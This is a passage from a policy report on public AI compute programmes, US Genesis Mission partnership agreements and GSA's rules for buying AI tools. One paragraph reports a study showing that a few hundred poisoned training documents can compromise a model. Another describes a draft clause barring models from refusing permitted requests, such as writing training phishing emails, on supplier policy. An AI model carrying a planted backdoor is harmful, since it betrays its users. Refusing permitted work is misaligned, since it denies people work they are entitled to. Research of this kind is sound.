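| US NAIRR | about 3.77 exaflops | $35m over five years, operations only | Over 800 projects | Researchers and teachers, in monthly rounds |
| UK Isambard-AI | 5,448 chips | £225m | Close to 4,000 users | Peer review, some lotteries, a share for start-ups |
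| EU gigafactories | At least 600,000 chips if all seven are built | About €1bn firm from the EU | None | Researchers, companies and public bodies |
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 38,000 chips on offer | ₹45.7bn budgeted for compute | 237 projects | Approved applicants, most paying part of the price |

### What this capacity can train

SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s, or about 220 for each chip in Isambard-AI. Using all of Colossus 2 for three months would take some 2.6 billion chip-hours, and Isambard-AI would need 55 years to do the same work. A single European gigafactory would come far closer to Colossus 2, especially since new chips each do the work of several H100s, but the largest private sites will also have grown by the time it opens.

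Public machines can nevertheless train useful models. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model, in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ in total. A single chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need 4.4 million hours. Isambard-AI could finish in about 33 days if it ran nothing else. The largest award in Britain's open call would cover only a third of the training.

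Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told TechInformed that Isambard-AI could train a latest-generation model in a few weeks. That is true of a model like Apertus but not of today's frontier models. Most academic work needs far less computing power. Researchers can adapt an existing open model, test it for dangerous behaviour or train many small models to compare methods, but they cannot repeat a frontier training run to see what went wrong in it.

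### Models built with public support

Apertus shows that a public laboratory can be more open than companies usually are. Its developers published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can check how the model was made. They reported multilingual results close to the best among models with equally open data. The leading commercial models set a much higher standard, which Apertus did not meet.

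South Korea organised a competition instead. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. It planned to eliminate some at regular intervals and set a target of 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 the ministry dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver had reused part of a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, which conflicted with the requirement to build independently. A competition has the same advantage as paying grants in stages, but a strict rule on independence can exclude a capable company for taking a common engineering shortcut.

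India has spread its support more widely. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for models, and the developers keep the intellectual property, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and other teams have built speech, video and multilingual models. The government announced the number of launches but no test scores, so its announcement is weak evidence of the models' quality.

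veda.ng, a commentary site, cites press reports that Sarvam's compute bill was ₹2.47 billion for 4,096 H100s over six months. That works out at about ₹138 an hour, close to the official bids. The reported subsidy was 40% of the bill, not the full cost, and could convert into a small government shareholding.

In Britain, a team led by University College London used Isambard-AI to train models that handle Welsh, Scots Gaelic and Cornish. Public support for such models is easier to justify because they don't need to match frontier models to be useful.

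### The case for a public option

The case for a public option, a publicly funded alternative to commercial compute and models, is strongest for research that companies have little reason to do or publish. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. They found that a few hundred documents could compromise a model, far fewer than they had expected, and every developer can use that finding.

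Such research is only partly independent when companies supply the resources. Anthropic helped with the poisoning study, and NAIRR relies on companies for part of its computing capacity. A researcher who wants to criticise a company's model would do better to use computing power that the company cannot withdraw.

Governments can also offer access on terms that serve the public. Kalash argues that AI companies that benefit from public compute, energy or contracts should provide something in return, such as affordable credits for universities or research access to their models. Britain could ask this of the start-ups it supplies. They would probably accept, since compute is hard for them to get elsewhere.

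A state that pools demand for computing power can get a discount. Indian bidders offered prices 42% below the market on average, according to a government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025). But suppliers are now asking to sell the same chips abroad at higher rates, which suggests that the low prices may not last without guaranteed demand.

*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that computing power is getting cheaper without public help, while chips lose most of their value within a few years, and that the money would be better spent on data in India's many languages. This additionality argument is strong against buying five years of chip time in advance but weaker against short rentals, because a doctoral student cannot wait five years for prices to fall.

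Public compute is also a subsidy to chip makers. McIntosh-Smith values each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 Nvidia chips at about £25,000, so about £136 million of British public money, or 60% of the machine's price, would have gone on them. Vouchers send public money to cloud companies, which may be the same firms whose dominance a public option is meant to reduce. Cambridge's switch to AMD helps modestly by giving the government a second supplier to bargain with, though researchers may have to adapt their software.

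These objections rule out a small public cluster as a way to compete at the frontier, but they are much weaker against one that serves hundreds of research teams and is heavily used.

### Counting use instead of chips

A count of chips can be misleading because many may be unused, as in India. *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (TelecomLive, March 2026) reported that only a fifth were in use and attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. According to press figures collected by veda.ng, suppliers had committed 33,099 chips, officials had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418. A senior official told Business Standard in October that demand was still too low.

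Suppliers, rather than Indian taxpayers, bore most of the cost of the idle chips, because the IndiaAI Mission had received only ₹4 billion by February 2026, under 4% of its five-year budget. Universities gained little. In March, academics and students had 36 of the 190 approved projects and government bodies had 78, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*.

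The official total of approved chip-hours probably leaves out the model builders. ANI reported 9.3 million chip-hours by August, enough to occupy 38,000 chips for ten days, but Sarvam's reported allocation alone comes to about 18 million.

Demand for British machines, by contrast, exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that start-ups had requested more than 67 million chip-hours in three months, or 1.4 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. People ask for more of anything that is free, so this does not prove that the work is worth its cost, but officials do have to choose carefully among the requests. Salmon describes a consultants' evaluation that found enough capacity in the early period but signs of a shortage since.

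The same evaluation counted 414 projects at 43 universities, and about two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI compute. But users who received free access have reason to praise the scheme, and some would have found compute elsewhere. Britain could get better evidence by comparing the winners and losers of its lotteries, since they differ only by chance. Unsuccessful applicants to the cloud voucher pilot are already expected to take part in its evaluation, although 20 winners is a small sample.

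A fall in a supercomputer's performance relative to other machines is easier to see. In a year, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer rankings, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. A lower rank matters little if researchers can still do their work. If they start turning down time on a machine or moving projects to newer chips, officials should replace it or rent computing power instead.

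Forecasts of demand deserve the same scrutiny. Salmon reports that the consultancy Technopolis estimates Britain already uses 33–40 billion H100-hours a year, with national facilities meeting about 15% of demand. Supplying 33 billion hours would require 3.8 million H100s running all year, more than either of ChinaTalk's two main estimates for the whole of China. Britain has one machine the size of Isambard-AI and would need about 100 to supply 15% of those hours.

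## Writing partnership agreements with AI developers

A government that only provides computing power has little say in the research people do with it. In a partnership, the government also shares the work, so the parties must agree beforehand who contributes what and who owns the results. These agreements vary widely within the Genesis Mission, the US programme for AI in science. Companies have pledged support worth billions of dollars, but the detailed terms the government has published apply to a much smaller amount of public money.

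### How the Genesis Mission grew

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 through an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). It put the Energy Department in charge of a platform to connect government supercomputers, data and AI models. According to COSSA's *Trump Administration launches AI-focused ‘Genesis Mission’*, the order describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection and includes plans to train models on them. Those datasets are much of what the government can offer AI developers.

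In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed memoranda of understanding with the Department of Energy. Some had only expressed interest, while others already had projects with the department, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). Amazon was already working with Idaho National Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*, and several laboratories were using OpenAI's models. The announcement therefore described some work that would have happened anyway.

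The Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026. Its members run working groups on data standards, computing, robotics and model testing, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). In March the department offered $293 million for research teams. Its presentation *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* describes small awards of $500,000–750,000 over nine months and large ones of $6–15 million over three years.

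The Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit groups four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). But companies make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The total had reached 297 projects by October, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

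### What the pledges are worth

The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners on the same day as the first projects. In October, 11 technology companies pledged $2.4 billion. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, and smaller amounts from six others. The public money is easier to value. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the first 278 projects account for $250 million.

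| Announcement | Stated value | Contents | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 memoranda, December 2025 | None | Plans to work together | Statements of intent | Department of Energy |
| Partner commitments, July 2026 | Over $800m | Credits, model access, cloud services, expertise and some cash | Pledges | Department of Energy |
| First 278 projects, July 2026 | $250m | Public money | Selected, subject to negotiation | FedScoop |
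| 11 companies, October 2026 | $2.4bn | AI tools and compute credits | Pledges | MeriTalk |
| 12 large projects, October 2026 | $159m | Public money | Awards announced | Department of Energy |

The October total may include some or all of the July commitments, so adding the two figures could count the same support twice. The department did not say how much of the $800 million was cash.

A dollar of cloud credit can be worth much less than a dollar of cash. If a cloud company pledges $100 million of credits at a list price of $12.50 per chip-hour, researchers get 8 million chip-hours. At a market rate of $2.75, they could buy the same time for $22 million. The company's own cost is lower still if the chips would otherwise be idle, and unused credits cost it nothing.

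A company can value the model access it contributes at retail prices, although each extra use costs it much less. Staff time may be the most useful contribution, since a developer's engineers know things about its models that outsiders don't, but a pledge of "expertise" means little unless the developer specifies how many people it will provide and for how long. An agreement should therefore state contributions in physical units, such as chip-hours on a named type of chip, and give delivery dates.

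### Three legal forms

A memorandum of understanding records what the parties hope to do together. It usually creates no enforceable duty to spend money or deliver anything, so either side can withdraw. Officials and companies can use one to start discussing a project before they know enough to write a contract. Radical AI, a New York start-up, had no project with the department when it signed, and its chief executive told FedScoop that the two sides went back and forth to tailor the text to the company's work.

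A cooperative research agreement binds a federal laboratory and a partner to a joint plan of work, with rules on inventions and confidentiality. Under the US law that created these agreements, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay its partner, though the partner may pay the laboratory. They suit a company that wants access to a laboratory's scientists or instruments and can cover its own costs.

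An other transaction agreement can include payments to the partner and binds both sides to the terms they negotiate, including those on ownership, audits and disputes. The Pentagon uses these agreements to develop military prototypes. Their flexibility helps companies that have never worked for the government, but a weak negotiator can give away protections that the standard rules would have provided.

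### The Energy Department's sample agreement

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains the terms the department offers to the research teams it funds. The terms are starting points for negotiation and do not govern the $2.4 billion in company pledges.

| Clause | Main terms | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The work must follow agreed milestones and support the national science platform | Recipients using public money for unrelated commercial work |
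| Payable milestones | Officials accept or reject a result within ten working days and pay within 30 days of a valid request | Paying for effort that produces nothing, and leaving recipients short of cash |
| Cost sharing | Where required, the recipient's share must be verifiable and come from non-federal sources | Recipients with nothing to lose if the project fails |
| Patents | The recipient owns its inventions, and the government gets a free, permanent licence | The public paying again to use what it funded |
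| Data | Recipients can keep some data confidential for a set period, but not summaries or general test results | Loss of trade secrets, and concealment of failure |
| Security | Foreign organisations need a waiver to take part, and the work must take place in the United States | Transfer of sensitive technology to rival states |
| Termination | Either side can leave with 30 days' notice, and officials can end the agreement over a missed deadline | Being stuck in a failing project |

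The patent clause also lets the government make an owner license an invention to someone else if the owner leaves it unused. It requires products based on the invention to be made mostly in the United States unless the owner shows that this isn't commercially feasible. An owner that breaks this requirement can lose every invention made under the agreement, without compensation.

For AI, owning model weights may matter more than owning patents, because the weights hold what a model has learned from the laboratory's data. The sample offers three options for cases where the partners further train a company's existing model on project data. The partner that does the training can own the new weights, both partners can own them, or the laboratory can own the design and training code while the company owns the weights.

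The parties also choose who may deploy the finished model. Under the first option, the company gets a free, permanent licence to deploy it in the United States, and the laboratory may not share non-public parts of it outside the government for two years. A company could therefore get a two-year head start with a model built partly on public data. Under the second, the department and the laboratory's operator can deploy the model, and the company may share it only with its support contractors. Officials should choose the first option only if they expect the company to bring the model to users the laboratory could not reach.

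For two years after a project with proprietary data ends, the security terms require the recipient to get permission before sharing non-public results with any foreign-controlled organisation, even one from an allied country. Oddly, the restriction does not cover open-source release, so a team refused permission to license its model to a Canadian company could publish the weights for everyone, including that company. Export controls still apply, and the partners must test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The exception protects open science, but it makes the two-year rule more of a commercial advantage for American companies than a barrier to foreign access.

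The termination terms favour the government. Payment depends on Congress continuing to provide money. If the department ends the agreement without giving a reason, one of its officials decides how much to pay for the unfinished milestone, and the recipient can appeal only to a more senior official in the same department. A start-up might accept these terms, but they give a frontier developer with plenty of other customers little reason to prioritise the department's project.

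### Paying for results

The sample agreement has two versions. In one, the department reimburses the recipient's costs as they arise. In the other, it pays a fixed sum for each completed milestone, which shifts the risk of failure and overspending to the recipient. If a project budgeted at $400 million ends up costing $600 million, a government that reimburses costs must find another $200 million or abandon the work, while under fixed payments the company must find the money.

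NASA's commercial cargo programme shows how paying by milestone can limit a government's losses when a partner fails. In 2006 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million to develop spacecraft that could supply the International Space Station. It used an early version of the legal authority behind other transaction agreements. Rocketplane Kistler completed its first milestones and received $32 million, about 15% of the sum promised, but then failed to raise the private money that a later milestone required. NASA ended the agreement in 2007 with $175 million unspent and used $170 million of it to bring in another company, Orbital Sciences.

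Both remaining companies reached the station. NASA paid SpaceX $396 million for 40 milestones, a little under half of what the work cost, and SpaceX covered the rest. In 2011 NASA estimated that if it had developed SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket itself, the work would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion, depending on how closely it followed its usual practices. SpaceX had spent about $300 million. Milestone payments probably explain only some of the saving, since SpaceX also made most of its parts in-house.

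Fixed payments also did not stop the price from rising. NASA added $118 million to each company's agreement for extra tests and development work, which raised SpaceX's total by 42% and Orbital's by 69%. SpaceX delivered its first cargo in 2012, about three years later than planned. But NASA could refuse to pay for unfinished work, which gave it more control over its spending than reimbursing the companies' costs would have.

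### Why AI milestones are harder to write

NASA could easily tell whether a spacecraft had delivered its cargo. In the sample agreement, the department left a blank for the performance an AI model must achieve to count as successful. Each team has to fill it in, and its choice largely determines whether the payment terms are meaningful.

One of the October projects plans to make a database of RNA structures five times larger. Officials can count the entries, but a larger database is useful only if models trained on it make better predictions. The department also wants AI to make power-grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster, but a team could meet that target with a model that makes bad decisions quickly. A better milestone would require the model to match expert decisions, at a stated speed, on past grid problems that the laboratory has kept secret from the team until the test. Otherwise, developers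 could train a model to pass the test.

The timing of payments also matters. The first milestone in the sample is to sign the project agreements and attend a kick-off meeting, the second is to prepare data, and the third is to produce a model. Suppose a $12 million award pays $2 million for the first milestone and $4 million for the second. The department would have paid half the money before anyone knew whether the model worked. NASA could also start with easy milestones, but Rocketplane Kistler's financing test came early enough for NASA to keep most of its money.

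University teams cannot take on risk as SpaceX did. They have no investors to pay researchers while they wait for a milestone, and basic research may fail for unforeseeable reasons. It is better to reimburse their costs, with a review before any larger award. NASA also gave its partners a reason to invest their own money by signing contracts worth $3.5 billion for cargo flights in 2008, before either company had reached the International Space Station. An AI tool for running particle accelerators has far fewer potential buyers, so its developers have less reason to invest.

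The department plans to review small projects after six months, but in March it set 17 December 2026 as the deadline for those teams to apply for large awards. The deadline is less than five months after the department announced the first projects, so teams will apply before the review has shown whether their approach works, unless the department moves the deadline, as it has said it may.

### Building computers together

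Some partnerships concern supercomputers instead of research projects. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is working with AMD on Lux and Discovery, and Argonne National Laboratory is working with Nvidia and Oracle on Equinox and Solstice. In GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026), Oak Ridge associate director Gina Tourassi explained that the laboratory is leasing Lux instead of buying it. The laboratory operates the machine and supplies the space, power, cooling and data.

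A lease that is short or includes upgrades can protect a laboratory from owning chips that quickly become outdated. The supplier gets a site with electricity, which is scarce, and scientists who learn to use its chips. If both partners can run work on a machine, the agreement should state each one's share of the hours and whose jobs go first when demand is high. Otherwise, a laboratory could provide the power for a machine that its researchers struggle to get time on.

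### Britain's memoranda

Britain has relied more openly on statements of intent. In 2025 its government signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They cover subjects such as using AI in public services, investing in infrastructure and sharing information about security. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its scientific models and planned an automated materials laboratory in the country. The UK AI Security Institute tests models under separate arrangements with developers.

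The British government published the texts, so anyone can see how little the companies promised. This is more useful than a list of signatories, particularly when companies can negotiate individual wording. Foxglove, a British campaign group, objected that OpenAI's memorandum was vague and that public data could be very valuable for training the company's next models. The memorandum did not hand over any data, so the objection applies more strongly to any agreements that follow, which officials should also publish.

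### Cheap influence, weak competition and unverified promises

Companies may gain data and influence in return for small contributions. A developer that pledges credits can learn which scientific problems its models fail on, and its staff can join the working groups that discuss how to test models. The sample agreement gives data some protection. Partners may not put protected data into public AI services without the owner's approval, and cloud suppliers must have controls that stop them from keeping the data or training on it. The department also requires products built for the programme to work with different types of hardware. These protections depend on the final contracts, and they do little to limit companies' influence. If a company helps write the test for its own product, officials should have someone independent run that test.

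Competition is a harder problem. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told an audience in May that the new partnerships avoid a long process, saying "let's make a business deal that works for industry and government". FedScoop reports that researchers were promised a choice of models with "No waiting on procurement" in a video of the programme's platform. This speed is valuable because a year of tendering could leave a laboratory with outdated chips. The department also chose its research projects through a merit review of thousands of applications, and it works with many competing suppliers.

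But free credits can determine later purchases, because a laboratory that builds its software around one company's model will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. Amazon has pledged up to $50 million in credits over three years, and MeriTalk reports that they apply to existing contracts, which favours agencies that already buy from the company. Before accepting credits, officials should ask what the service will cost afterwards and run the same task on a rival's system.

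The pledges are also difficult to verify. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that the White House did not say when companies would deliver the credits, how agencies would share them or how their value was calculated. The department's July and October awards total about $409 million, more than the $293 million offered in the original call. The department may have enlarged the call or included money for later years that Congress has not yet provided.

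The consortium's job includes tracking the success of projects, so it could also publish a quarterly account of what each company has promised, what it has delivered and how much researchers have used. Warning signs would include announced contributions that keep growing while the hours researchers use do not, milestones that are repeatedly extended, and targets that officials rewrite after seeing the results. A company that refuses to have its contributions counted in chip-hours or staff months has probably not decided what it is giving.

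## Buying AI for civilian government

When an agency needs a working tool to sort letters or search case files, it can usually buy one instead of partnering to develop one. It has to define its need, test the candidates, agree terms, monitor the product and eventually leave the supplier. Since August 2025, US agencies have been able to buy leading chatbots for a dollar or less. Leaving a supplier can cost much more, and an agency has the most power to limit that cost before it signs the contract.

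### From need to exit

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US agencies can use. In GSA's *Buy SI*, it tells them to begin with a problem instead of a product. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's official term for AI since September 2026.) A precise need also shows how much a tool is worth. Suppose a benefits office receives 200,000 letters a year and staff take six minutes to sort each one, or 20,000 hours in total. An AI tool could sort them all, but each mistake would take 20 minutes to put right:

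| Letters sorted correctly | Hours spent on mistakes | Hours saved | Value at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,667 | 13,333 | $667,000 |
| 80% | 13,333 | 6,667 | $333,000 |
| 70% | 20,000 | 0 | $0 |

The office should therefore test accuracy before it discusses price. It could give each candidate tool 400 letters that staff have already sorted and the supplier has never seen. A score of 90% on that many letters is accurate to within about three percentage points. GSA recommends a pilot with a small group of users and points out that an agency may already have a suitable tool in software it owns.

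The contract must then specify where data goes and who may see it. Cloud suppliers must have, or be obtaining, authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. GSA advises agencies to cap usage and review consumption reports once the tool is in use. The office should also repeat its 400-letter test whenever the supplier changes the model.

GSA's list of best practices ends with controlling costs and has no step for leaving a supplier. An agency can plan for leaving by exporting its data during the pilot and loading it into a rival's product. If the transfer fails, the agency can still choose another supplier.

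### What a one-dollar chatbot costs

The cheap offers came through OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating prices for the whole government. GovExec reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic and Google soon made similar offers. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

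These offers let agencies try a product before committing to a long procurement. Like the Genesis Mission's free credits, they can also create lock-in, where a customer stays with a worse or more expensive product because switching costs too much. If retraining staff and rebuilding tools would cost an agency $1.8 million, and the next contract lasts two years, its current supplier can charge up to $900,000 a year more than a rival before switching saves money. At that price, the agency would pay $1.8 million extra over the contract, more than it saved from a free first year worth $1 million.

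Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thinks habit is a bigger obstacle to changing suppliers than technology. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to delete her Claude account and the projects in it. Federal purchasing rules already warn against suppliers who price below cost to win a customer and then recover the loss later. Small companies may be unable to match a one-dollar offer, which would leave an agency with fewer alternatives at renewal.

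Some of the renewal terms are now public. GSA's price list of 25 November 2026 gives the current ones:

| Product | Near-free price | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1, per agency or per user (reports differ) | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Same price until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |
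| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |

Gemini customers must renew at a per-user price when the promotion ends, according to the reseller Carahsoft. ChatGPT and Claude customers now pay per token of input and output. The OpenAI agreement has no platform fee or minimum order (GSA 2026). These terms are better than a supplier would have offered customers with no alternative, probably because agencies could choose among several competing products.

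Paying by the token makes the bill harder to predict. Suppose an agency has 5,000 users and pays $5 per million tokens after the discount. If 4,750 of them use a million tokens a month each, they cost $23,750 a month. If the other 250 run automated tasks that use 100 million each, they cost $125,000 a month. The yearly bill is about $1.8 million, and 5% of users account for 84% of it. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* quotes the research firm Forrester warning of this pattern. Even with a percentage discount, the bill still depends on the supplier's list price and on how many tokens a new model needs for each task.

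GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings for some 3.5 million employees, or about $400 per employee. If that figure compares the promotional price with the normal one, it is a true saving only for agencies that would have paid the normal price without the agreements. For other agencies, the tools save money only if they improve the work.

Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026) describes an industry paper that recommends agencies record the problem being solved, the number of users, the full-price cost and the measurable benefit before they renew. The paper also suggests buying through platforms that offer several companies' models. That would make changing models easier, but the agency could become locked into the platform instead.

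### The budget office's memoranda

The White House Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, on the use of AI, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before relying on it, assess its effects on people and keep monitoring it. High-impact AI includes systems that help decide whether someone receives a public benefit. M-25-22, on buying AI, directs them to prefer American AI, to seek contract terms that let them move their data and models elsewhere, and to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

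A third memorandum, dated 11 December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against what he calls "woke AI". Language models must be truthful and politically neutral, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into their answers, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies. They must also get enough information from suppliers to judge whether a model complies.

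Much of that information comes from the companies being judged. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Neutrality is also much harder to test than letter sorting, because officials may disagree about the correct answer.

### Three versions of one clause

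GSA turned these policies into a standard contract clause. The clause's three versions show how much pressure from suppliers can change the terms of a purchase. GSA published the first draft in March 2026, soon after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over permitted uses. The second followed in June, and the final version took effect on 19 October.

| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
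|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes set out in the contract | Use of the model, while the supplier keeps ownership |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Maximise use of US-controlled models | Maximise use of US systems |
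| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Must comply | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until problems are fixed | Until problems are fixed | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Percentage cap set by the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would also have barred an AI system from refusing requests because of its supplier's policies. For example, if an agency wanted fake phishing emails to train its staff, the system could not have refused because of a company rule against writing them. The draft's ban on foreign components would have covered even open-source software and published research (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding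 Requirements*, 2026), so few modern AI products could have complied.

GSA dropped both terms in June but made the neutrality rule stricter, then relaxed the rule in the final version. The new scope excludes contractors that use AI only for their own back-office work and products in which a language model is incidental, but it expressly includes AI-enabled document tools. Contracting officers will therefore have to decide when a writing assistant inside an office package is important enough to be covered.

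### Data, notices and the right to stop

The government owns what its staff put into the model, what the model produces, and any customisation made specifically for the government. The supplier keeps the underlying model and whatever it owned before. If an agency pays to adapt a company's closed model, it owns the adaptation but cannot run it without the company's model. The agency should therefore keep the examples it used for training, which it can take to another supplier.

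Suppliers may not train or improve their models with government data unless the contract expressly allows it, MeriTalk reports. The final terms let them keep general improvements that do not derive from or reveal that data, according to Mondaq (2026). An agency would struggle to check compliance from outside, because a model's weights do not show which documents it was trained on. Audit logs and limits on who can open the data protect it better than a contractual promise alone.

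A supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning about it. It must also report any security incident that may affect government data, such as an intruder who may have read an agency's prompts, within 72 hours of discovering it, then give daily updates until it resolves the incident. Many suppliers resell another company's model and may not hear of a problem for days, so they need a shorter reporting deadline in their own contracts with the developer.

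Suppliers must also give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). That gives the benefits office time to run its 400 letters through the new model. When the contract ends, the supplier must help export the data in a standard format and then delete its copies.

The government can suspend use of a model at any time, but if staff have no other way to do the work, suspension hurts the agency as much as the supplier. The liability cap also leaves the agency with some of the cost of shutting a system down. If officials end a $2 million order because the supplier broke its terms, and the shutdown costs $800,000, the supplier pays at most $500,000. On a $0.47 order, the cap would be 12 cents. An agency that accepts a nearly free offer therefore needs to negotiate separate exit terms.

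GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a provisional change to its own purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking and stays in force until GSA withdraws or codifies it. Contracting officers can add the clause to existing contracts. It governs GSA's contracts, not every federal purchase.

### Objections from industry and civil-liberties groups

Suppliers objected most to duties they could not carry out. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in the June draft but called some obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights may not know that a federal contractor is using them. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who made the model. GSA largely accepted this, and the final version passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government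 data.

According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the exemption from foreign-control rules covers only models whose developers publish their architecture, code and data as well as their weights. This excludes many of the leading open models, whose developers publish only the weights.

Civil-liberties groups were more worried about political pressure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology had opposed the neutrality rules. After GSA softened them, the Center's Quinn Anex-Ries called the result "a better balance" but said officials could still try to coerce a supplier (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). GSA can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said people could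 interpret very differently.

Their concern is well founded, because an official who can choose the test and suspend the product at any time has considerable influence over a supplier, even if the supplier is formally required only to make reasonable efforts. Publishing the tests after each use would make it harder for officials to apply them for political reasons.

In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), Tillipman instead objected that the March draft combined protections for buyers with sourcing rules and political conditions. She agreed that federal contracts had weak exit rights and too little testing. The later versions support her argument, since GSA kept most of the protections and removed or softened the terms she considered excessive.

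### How purchases steer innovation

A government can influence what companies develop by promising to buy a product that does not yet exist, or by requiring a feature that suppliers then build for everyone. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observes that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become unofficial rules for the industry. Civilian buyers could do the same by requiring audit logs or data export. They are less likely to influence how frontier models are trained, because their contracts are small compared with the developers' other business.

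Government can also supply data. A company that works for the police can gain access to surveillance video, which it can use to train its software. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied this in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), using contracts between Chinese police agencies and facial-recognition companies. The economists used the local police's capacity to collect video to estimate how much each contract offered. They then compared how companies' software output changed after they won contracts with plenty of data and contracts with little.

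Companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than companies whose contracts gave them less data. The likely reason is that a company can reuse the data, or an algorithm trained on it, in products for shops and banks. Income and prestige alone cannot easily explain the difference, because both groups had gained a government customer. However, the police did not assign contracts at random, and a count of software products does not measure their quality or the harm that surveillance does to the people filmed.

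The result probably does not carry over to general-purpose frontier models. Facial-recognition companies needed large amounts of one kind of data that the police held, whereas frontier developers train on text, code and images from many sources. GSA's clause also bars developers from training on government data unless a contract permits it. The finding is more relevant to specialised tools, such as software that reads old land records. An agency could remove personal details from those records and license them for training in return for a lower price or a share of the rights.

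### Signs of a bad purchase

Officials can spot many poor purchases before renewal:

- The order names a product, but nobody can say which task it should improve or how well staff did that task before.
- The supplier chose the test examples, or the agency has not repeated the test since the model changed.
- The contract gives an introductory price but no renewal price.
- Reports count logins and prompts, but not errors, waiting times or hours saved.
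- A few users account for most of the bill, and no one has set a limit.
- The contractor does not know which company's model it is running, or how soon that company would report a breach.
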